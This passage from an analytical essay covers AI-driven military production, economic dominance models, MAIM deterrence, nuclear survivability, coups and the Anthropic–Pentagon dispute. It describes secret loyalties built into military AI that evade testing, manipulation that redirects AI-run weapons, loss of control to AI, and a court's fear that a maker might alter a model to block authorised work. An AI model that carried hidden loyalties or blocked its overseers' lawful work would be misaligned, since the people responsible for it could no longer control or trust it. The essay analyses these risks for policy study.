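Russia and Ukraine spend less on future factories because they need weapons immediately. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. That figure is an official wartime claim, and it counts small quadcopters together with large attack drones. In late 2025, Russia made its drone forces a separate branch of the military.

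Russia expanded production of its Shahed-type drones more by hiring workers than by adding robots. The main plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, recruited teenage students from a local technical college and young women from several African countries. Such a wide search for workers suggests that the plant could not run without them. Russia still fired tens of thousands of Shaheds, so production on that scale evidently does not require full automation.

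Urbanski estimates that Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. The figure is broadly consistent with official plans. In March 2025, the defence ministry said it intended to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones that year for more than $2.6 billion. *Pentagon'un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı* (Oral, 2026) puts production for 2026 at 6 to 7 million. At that rate, Ukraine makes as many small attack drones in 10 to 12 days as the Pentagon hopes to buy through the whole Drone Dominance Program.

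The Ukrainian plan implies a price of about $580 a drone, roughly a tenth of the American average. Roblin writes that American unit costs are approaching those in Russia and Ukraine, but that seems inconsistent with these totals. Part of the gap may come from contest costs and equipment that only the American budget includes. The rest probably comes from avoiding Chinese parts. Ukraine's low price depends on China continuing to sell those parts.

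Ukraine has done more than the United States to connect battle results with production. Under a government scheme, drone units upload video of their strikes, and officials check the footage and award points. The units can spend these points on drones and other equipment in an online government market. A drone that keeps missing earns its users no points, so they order a different one, and its maker loses business within weeks. This guides factories faster than any ministry planner could, but people still judge the video, choose the drones and assemble most of them. The scheme can also distort the fighting, because a unit short of drones has a reason to seek out the targets that earn the most points.

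### Whether any government plans the whole chain

None of the four governments has published a plan to connect automated mines, factories and targeting in one system. Among American documents, the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 comes closest. One of its priority projects, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons in hours rather than years. Another would use AI agents in planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. Together with the Autonomous Warfare Command, these projects would connect targeting, battle results and weapons design. They would not automate the supply of motors, explosives or magnets, which is what is holding up American production.

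The lack of a published plan is stronger evidence that the United States has no plan than that China has none. The Pentagon has to explain its spending to Congress, and an effort to automate everything from mines to missiles would be too expensive to hide completely. China could coordinate its mining, robotics and weapons programmes without announcing it. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but this is a prediction about how wars will change rather than an industrial plan.

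A government could also acquire much of an automated production chain without planning to. If China's mining industry met its automation targets and humanoid robots became useful, the Chinese military could buy from a largely automated economy that civilian agencies had built for safety and profit. The American approach depends more on military demand, which has so far increased the production of drones faster than the production of their parts.

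## Whether a lead would last, and what the state behind could do

A country could automate its economy first, by plan or because its companies saw a profit in it, and still lose the lead within a few years. How long the lead lasts depends on whether growth stays steady or speeds up, how fast technology spreads, and how the trailing state responds.

### When a lead widens

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would still be after both had doubled ten times. Binder's Von Neumann rate describes growth of this kind, because a country with twice as many factories does not grow any faster.

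The ratio widens if larger economies grow faster. Davidson illustrates this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* the number of years and *k* a constant. An economy that follows this path grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Suppose one economy has a size of 1 and starts out growing at 5 per cent a year, while another has a size of 2 and starts at 10 per cent. After five years the larger one is three times the size of the smaller, and after nine years 11 times. In the tenth year the formula gives it infinite output, so growth of this kind can last only for a limited period.

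Davidson expects growth to accelerate because an economy with AGI can turn its output into more labour, which then produces more output. A larger economy can also pay for more research. As growth accelerates, the same delay leaves a country further behind. A country one year behind has half the leader's output when output doubles yearly, but only a sixteenth when it doubles every three months.

When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the follower can catch up. Like Shulman, Davidson thinks the leader might prevent this by taking unowned resources first, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

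### Davidson's objections to his own argument

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so a leader has to outgrow whole trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves and had the same AI, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. The comparison is loose, since Britain started from a far smaller share and took generations.

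No country can make everything it needs. If the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to work out for itself how to build the most advanced lithography machines. Davidson supposes that a complete end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of the total would stay the same, so a country with more than half would still be on course to outgrow the rest, and could use that prospect to bargain for better terms of trade.

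Davidson considers the loss a minor sacrifice if growth is fast enough. To make up a threefold loss, an economy has to double about 1.6 times. That takes seven weeks if output doubles every month, 19 months if it doubles every year, and six to eight years at the likely pace of the first doubling. Cutting off trade would therefore take longest to recover from at the start, when a leader would most want to shut others out. Davidson's more gradual version, in which the leader slowly replaces foreign suppliers, is easier to believe.

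Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others, the hardest objection to answer. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies others had invented. A rival can take apart any robot it buys, and it can train its own AI on the answers of a model the leader sells online. Companies in the leading country would also spread the technology themselves. He describes American AI telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to be outside it too.

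To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies many profitable sales. Davidson thinks that could happen if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

The last objection Davidson considers is that members of a bloc might refuse to begin because they foresee the same strategy being used against them. If 51 of 100 equal owners joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could keep its own regions from breaking away. He concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He holds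 this view tentatively, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force.

Some forecasters think the technology would spread to rivals too slowly to matter. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and an army with weapons 50 years ahead could beat a much larger one. On this view, even a small country could overtake the great powers.

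The multiplication is sound for designs and for software weapons such as cyberattack tools, but doubtful for anything that a factory has to produce. An industry that doubles every year grows only 1.4-fold in six months, and a new missile can't be produced until someone has built the plant. The leader would also need companies such as ASML, which could wait half a year and sell to the follower instead. A six-month lead would be decisive if AI found a way to build factories in weeks, or if the leader used those months to cripple its rival's AI.

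### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organization RAND, asks when a lead in AGI fades and when it feeds on itself. His term for the second outcome is a decisive economic advantage: economic feedback keeps widening the lead until the follower can no longer catch up. He follows four gaps between a leader and a follower:

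- technology (*x*), how good each side's AI is
- deployment (*z*), how widely each economy uses it
- hardware (*h*), the chips, data centres and power available to run it
- income (*y*), which depends on the other gaps and on investment

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 4.6 means that the leader is a hundred times ahead. After any head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

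change in *x* = *λₓx* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ_z z* − *τ*(*z* − *h*)

change in *h* = *μy* + *λₕh*

The term with *τ* applies only if *z* is larger than *h*, that is, if the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. In that case *h* also replaces *z* in the equation for technology, because developers learn nothing from AI that can't be run.

A negative *λ* means that a lead fades as others copy it. At −0.14, the gap halves in five years. The other parameters measure feedback. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology (*β*), better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

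Feedback between technology and deployment can outweigh fading. Suppose that both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year and that *β* and *ρ* are each 0.3. If the two gaps start out equal, each shrinks by 0.2 of its size and grows by 0.3, so both widen. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.1, both close. In general, if both leads would fade on their own, they widen together when

*βρ* > *λₓλ_z*

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

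| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Technology and deployment can drive each other, and income follows at once | The shortage slows the leader until its income buys more hardware |
| Slow investment | The same feedback operates, but income follows later | Income, hardware and technology reinforce each other with delays |

A lead can become self-sustaining in all four cases. Slow investment gives the follower more time but cannot stop a technology lead that is already self-sustaining. A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first, but later protects its lead if the follower cannot afford to overcome its own shortage.

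Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, half with fast investment and half with slow. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the other inputs were random draws from wide ranges. The table averages the fast and slow runs.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
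| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The lead widened in about 79 per cent of all runs and reached a hundredfold in 51 per cent. In the runs where it widened without reaching a hundredfold, the leader finished only about 30 per cent ahead on average. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

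These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero widens the gap in his equations, so five-eighths of the runs were bound to diverge. A positive *λₓ* represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Such runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold leads. Assuming the draws split as expected, about 78 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold lead, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of those without one. The model gives little reason to expect extreme dominance unless a lead in AI reinforces itself, and Sytsma says there is no historical precedent for estimating how strongly it would.

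He also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies needed to expand hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The next table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold lead that would otherwise have occurred.

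| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, without | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, with intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Acting early helped most during an intelligence explosion, when denial was least likely to succeed. Strong denial then worked about a quarter of the time if it began early, and the rate fell quickly with delay. Sytsma's results support his conclusion that timing matters more than strength only for intelligence explosions. Without one, strong denial worked almost as well when it began somewhat later, and strength made the larger difference. Denial did poorly against an explosion partly because of the size of the policy. Medium denial lowers *λₓ* by only 0.04, too little to bring most positive values below zero.

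Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and stays under control, that each economy makes a single product, and that the strength of every feedback stays constant. If AI does some work less well than people, the timing changes, but dominance is not ruled out. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit. He leaves out alliances and war, and does not claim that a richer state could coerce a poorer one. The hardware in his model is computing equipment, so the results apply only indirectly to steelworks and drone plants.

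### Copying and espionage

Stealing an AI model could close a technology gap overnight, because a trained model is a set of files. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that it was only about six months behind the United States in AI. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and robots for it to direct.

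Machines take longer to copy. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Union after raids on Japan, and Soviet engineers took one apart to copy it. Their version first flew in 1947. In an economy that doubled every year, a copier nearly three years behind would have about an eighth of the leader's output. AI would probably shorten the work of measuring and redrawing parts, but the copier would still have to produce the right alloys and tools.

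Copying also fails if the leader improves faster than the follower can imitate. The leader could use its better AI to catch spies and protect its networks, although it cannot easily hide products it sells by the million. Espionage therefore works better against a leader that trades than against one that has followed Davidson's advice on how to outgrow the world.

### Withholding minerals and chip equipment

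Sytsma's denial policy works only if the follower controls something the leader needs. Both likely rivals do, because China has magnets and refined minerals, and the United States and its allies have the most advanced chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell ASML's most advanced machines there. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and some foreign car makers had to stop production within weeks.

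A supplier that withholds minerals loses leverage as its customers find alternatives. After Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stalled during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for mining in Australia, built up stocks and learned to use less. Its dependence on China fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade. A leading state with millions of robots could build mines and refineries much faster than Japan did. Withholding minerals would therefore hurt the leader most before it had those robots, when it might not yet look dangerous.

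Chip equipment is harder to replace than ore, because only a few companies and their suppliers know how to make it. Even so, controls on chips do not stop all progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 whose developers needed much less infrastructure than American companies used, partly because of better algorithms. A leader can use the same controls to keep a follower behind, as Davidson imagines an American-led bloc doing to outgrow its rivals.

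Both sides lose money when trade stops, and the leader can retaliate. If the follower needs the leader's AI or robots to keep its own factories competitive, it may back down first.

### Finding allies

A follower could also join with other countries that fear being left behind. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of world output, the follower 20 per cent, and everyone else the remaining 40. A bloc of the follower and all the others would have one and a half times the leader's output. If its members shared AI about as good as the leader's, and larger economies grew faster, the bloc would outgrow the leader. If both grew at the same rate, the bloc would stay one and a half times as large.

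Countries that control a supply bottleneck are worth more to an alliance than other countries with the same output. The Netherlands produces about 1 per cent of world output, but without the Dutch company ASML, neither side could easily expand its production of advanced chips.

The leader can break up an alliance of followers by offering cheap robots and AI to any member that leaves. Each member gains by accepting while the others stay in, and the offer becomes more attractive as the leader pulls ahead. Members also have to trust each other with their best technology, and a large follower may frighten its neighbours more than a distant leader does. Allies therefore have to commit early, while the threat is still only predicted.

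### Sabotage and attack

A follower that cannot grow faster can try to slow the leader. If output doubles every year, a follower two years behind would have to destroy three-quarters of the leader's industry and escape similar damage itself to draw level. A cyberattack is unlikely to do that much damage, so a saboteur would aim at bottlenecks, including the data centres that run the robots.

Past sabotage has usually only delayed the programmes it targeted. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. An automated economy might rebuild faster than Iran or Iraq did, because robots would do the construction. Wildeford and Delaney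 add that a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its AI training elsewhere or put the computers underground.

Delaying the leader can still help the follower if it uses the time to finish its own AI or factories. The delay helps much less if both sides then grow at the same rate and the leader has started guarding its bottlenecks.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could turn the threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. A government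 that expects its project to be disabled has little reason to attempt it.

The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. To keep such attacks limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance which projects they would consider threatening. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities, and to show rivals enough to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

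Critics doubt that states would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would draw the line. In a comment below their article, a defender of MAIM proposes drawing it at thousands of AIs carrying out AI research with no people involved. The commenter expects such an effort to take months and to be visible to spies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that early stages of this are arguably already under way, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. If so, a rival would have to decide how much automation to tolerate before acting.

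Spies could also get the facts wrong. In an example from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Analysts might also miss a better algorithm, because it needs no new building. A government has reason to wait if it fears acting on a false alarm, but reason to attack if it fears missing a real advance. Each government also knows that its rival faces the same choice, which gives it a reason to strike first. Agents who get close enough to monitor a project can also steal from it, so neither side is likely to welcome them.

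The threat may not be believable even when the facts are clear. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, according to Wildeford and Delaney, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that Washington make credible commitments to respond, for example with sanctions, if anyone steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Washington would keep most of the detailed policy secret and publish a deliberately less specific version. The better these commitments worked, the less MAIM would deter an American bid for dominance.

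Better security would have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a dangerously unstable situation. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage could stop progress.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, starts from the claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It argues that the impulse to sabotage would exist in any case, and that the right measures could make it less dangerous. MIRI agrees about the impulse. The two sides disagree mainly about whether rules and communication could keep it from leading to war. For now the critics have the stronger case, because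 no government has said where its red lines are.

MAIM would be even harder to apply to factories. A frontier AI project needs a few enormous data centres, while an automated economy consists of thousands of plants. Most of these also serve civilians, and no single one amounts to a bid for dominance. A follower would have to act against the AI before the robots spread, or bomb a larger number of plants each year.

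### Whether nuclear weapons protect a state that has been outproduced

The American economy is very roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, about the gap Shulman warns of. Yet the United States has not disarmed North Korea, despite decades of pressure on it to give up its nuclear weapons. A huge difference in production therefore need not end in conquest. North Korea's artillery near Seoul and its alliance with China also protect it, so the case does not show how much the nuclear weapons contribute.

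A leader that wanted to coerce a nuclear-armed follower safely would have to remove nearly all of the follower's ability to retaliate. If the follower has *N* warheads, a surprise attack stops a share *a* of them from launching, and missile defences shoot down a share *b* of the rest, the expected number that arrive is

*N* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

If the follower has 300 warheads, and the leader's attack stops 95 per cent of them and its defences stop 90 per cent of the rest, an average of 1.5 get through. If those shares rise to 99 and 95 per cent, the average falls to 0.15, but there is still about a 14 per cent chance that at least one city is hit, assuming that each warhead's fate is independent. In reality their fates are linked, because a single submarine that escaped detection could launch dozens, and a successful cyberattack on the follower's command system could prevent any from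 being launched.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that no state has a decisive military advantage unless it can defeat this threat. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not accept the loss of a major city to do so. To remove that risk, the leader would have to combine sensors that could find submarines in the open ocean and road-mobile missile launchers, weapons that could reach them all almost simultaneously, and defences against whatever was left.

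An automated industry could build underwater sensors and interceptors by the thousand, and enough drones to follow every launcher. But a follower with a much smaller economy could also produce more warheads, decoys and false launchers, and doubling its arsenal would double the number of warheads that survive. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle against such countermeasures, while other analysts fear that AI could expose submarines or make missile defence leak-proof. The leading state could not properly test whether a surprise attack would work, because it cannot rehearse one on its rival's real forces, so a president who ordered an attack would be relying on a calculation with millions of lives at stake.

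Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its other interests. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, because it did not expect Britain to use them over a small, distant territory. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could let a state dominate below the nuclear threshold, with cyberattacks or advanced drones, even if its rival's nuclear deterrent survived. A leader that could build drones and ships without limit might close a sea route, take disputed islands or win over the follower's allies, keeping each step too small to justify a nuclear reply. The follower could then lose much of its influence even if its nuclear weapons kept it safe from invasion.

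### Fear of falling behind and preventive war

German leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia's army to be too strong for them within about three years. Rendall and colleagues warn that the prospect of superintelligence could produce the same fear. But falling behind does not always lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it without a fight, and the Soviet Union did not attack when its economy fell further behind in the 1980s. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had its own. American leaders did neither. In the 1960s they considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it.

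A simple calculation shows what would make a preventive attack attractive. Let *q* be the chance that the follower ends up dominated if it waits, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, *D* the harm of being dominated and *W* the harm of the war. Attacking looks better than waiting if

*W* < *q* × *s* × *D*

If *q* and *s* are both one half, domination has to be more than four times as bad as the war for a preventive attack to be worthwhile. When the leader can rebuild quickly, *s* is low, and when both sides have nuclear weapons, *W* may be close to the worst possible outcome. The conditions that make MAIM's threats hard to believe therefore also make a preventive attack less tempting.

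Leaders might still persuade themselves that the war would stay small. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a rival could choose a limited attack on data centres and chip plants, with cyber weapons or ordinary missiles, and expect the United States not to answer with nuclear weapons. The rival would have to act before the new AI was finished. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could change minds.

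Industrial growth alone would give a weaker reason to attack, at least at first. If output doubles every year and the follower is already growing at the same rate, waiting does not worsen its relative position. But if growth is accelerating, or the follower has no AGI and cannot get it, every month of waiting reduces its chances in a later war.

This fear is most likely to start a war over Taiwan, because Taiwan has chip plants and China claims it as its territory. Export controls add to the danger because they stop China from buying the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose if a war destroys the plants that make them.

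## What could hold governments back

A government that fears a faster-growing rival has reasons to stop short of an arsenal that runs without people. Someone could turn the machines on the leaders who ordered them. The laws of war limit what an army may attack, software companies can refuse to sell, and rivals can agree to hold back if they can check each other's compliance. So far these constraints have not stopped any major military power from developing autonomous weapons, and they apply very little to the mines and factories that would supply them.

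### The danger to the builder

The 1991 Moscow coup collapsed after soldiers refused orders. A robot army would obey whoever controlled its software, so coup plotters would have far fewer people to win over.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him rather than the constitution. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that tests fail to find. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. Shulman raised the same worry in the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggested training military and police AI to refuse unlawful orders, and letting rival branches of government inspect the training.

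Buying from several suppliers would also help. Suppose each supplier's software has a 10 per cent chance of carrying a secret loyalty. If one supplier equips the whole force, a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of being able to use it. If three suppliers equip a third each, and a coup needs two of the three, the chance is at most

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

This works only if the suppliers' software is independent. If all three build on the same AI model, a hidden flaw in that model affects the whole force and the chance returns to 10 per cent.

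Binder is more concerned that citizens could lose power gradually, without a coup, as rulers stop needing them as taxpayers and soldiers. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", and he compares citizens to horses, which ploughed fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them.

Norway is the usual counterexample to arguments that oil leads to tyranny. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. A country that wrote protections into its constitution before it automated might also stay democratic. But Norway still taxes its citizens and conscripts some of them, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither their taxes nor their military service. Binder himself thinks the outcome is open and expects politics to decide it.

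These dangers worry legislators, judges and generals more than they worry a ruler who expects to hold the controls. Rulers have often accepted weaker armies to protect their own power. Saddam Hussein, for example, divided Iraq's forces into rival organizations that watched one another, which made it harder both to stage a coup and to fight a war. But fear of losing power may also push a ruler to automate, because the people he fears are his human officers. The danger of a coup therefore restrains governments mainly where power is already divided.

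Losing control to the AI itself would threaten every ruler. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a third danger of an AI race, besides being overtaken and starting a war. An AI that ran the arms factories as well as the weapons would have a supply of ammunition, which human rebels usually lack. Failures short of losing control could also be disastrous. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that manipulation can fool the most advanced AI systems. An enemy that found one such trick could stop or redirect every machine running the same software, whereas it would have to bribe soldiers one at a time.

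This danger has led to some restraint over nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use them. Some states may still automate launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and think that a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar.

For drones and planning software, fear of being slow has so far outweighed caution. In his strategy memo, Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States may have more room to be careful than the memo implies.

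### What the laws of war require

The laws of war govern attacks. They say almost nothing about how many weapons a state may own or whether people build them. The fullest statement of the rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977 that the United States signed but never ratified, though it accepts many of the rules as binding custom. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

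1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
2. choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible
3. refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage
4. cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive

None of these duties explicitly requires a person to approve each target. A commander could lawfully send an autonomous weapon to hunt tanks in an empty desert if tests had shown that it reliably recognized tanks. Using the same weapon in a city would be much harder to justify, because the third duty requires weighing a target's value against the lives around it, and the commander would have to do that before launch.

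The duty to cancel an attack is especially hard to meet with drones like the one Russia sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna and so could not be called back. An artillery shell cannot be called back either, but it lands within a minute or two, while a drone may fly for an hour as people arrive at the target. Unless the software can detect them and turn the drone away, the attacker's last check of the target is out of date by the time the drone strikes.

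Additional Protocol I also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. Courts can punish a commander who deliberately attacks civilians, but they would struggle to convict anyone when a program makes a mistake its operators did not foresee. The law therefore restrains armies that want to obey it and have influential lawyers, but it has done little to stop other armies.

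### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop" who approves each strike, though many people believe it does. A commander can exercise the required judgment when deciding where and when to release the weapon, even if software picks every target afterwards.

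More concretely, the directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must attack only within the time and area its commander set, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions. Pentagon lawyers review it, and three senior officials must approve it before development and again before use in the field.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle and, since 2023, some that defend uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Most of these rules don't cover software such as Maven because a person still selects the target, even if they have only seconds to do it.

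The directive is department policy, not law, so a secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress only requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days. Hegseth did not need to amend the directive in January 2026 when he ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Neither the law nor the directive prohibits autonomous weapons as such, so the new wording removed any stricter limits in a supplier's terms.

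### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes those phrases from a court opinion.

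On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. The deadline fell in early September, so American forces could keep using Claude throughout the first 38 days of bombing.

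Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

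Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the ban on Claude in defence work remains in force.

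Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorized. An army does need to know that its software will not stop working during a battle because the maker objects. This danger resembles that of secret loyalties, except that the software would serve a company's principles rather than a plotter's ambition. But a supplier's ability to refuse is also one of the few checks on military AI from outside the government, and the Pentagon's remedy removes it.

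The effect of a company's refusal to supply military AI depends on whether other companies will supply it instead. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over, and Maven kept growing with no noticeable slowdown. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Refusing to supply Claude would not prevent autonomous weapons. Drones like the one at Zaporizhzhia run on cheap computers, and a competent team can train its own recognition models for them. Large language models matter more for planning campaigns and searching intelligence, and replacing one used for these tasks takes months of work. A sole supplier such as ASML could hold back a government for much longer.

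The Pentagon's response may also discourage other suppliers from refusing. Anthropic says the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier can perhaps afford to lose a $200 million contract, but probably not if it sells mainly to the armed forces.

### The United Nations vote and the Geneva talks

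Supporters of a treaty often point to a United Nations vote on autonomous weapons. On 6 November 2025, a General Assembly committee passed the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia and the United States voted against it. A newer resolution won 163 votes, the campaign reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

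The 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that only urged countries to finish drafting elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". It was not a ban, and General Assembly resolutions on weapons are not binding. The drafting takes place in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one member can in effect block the rest.

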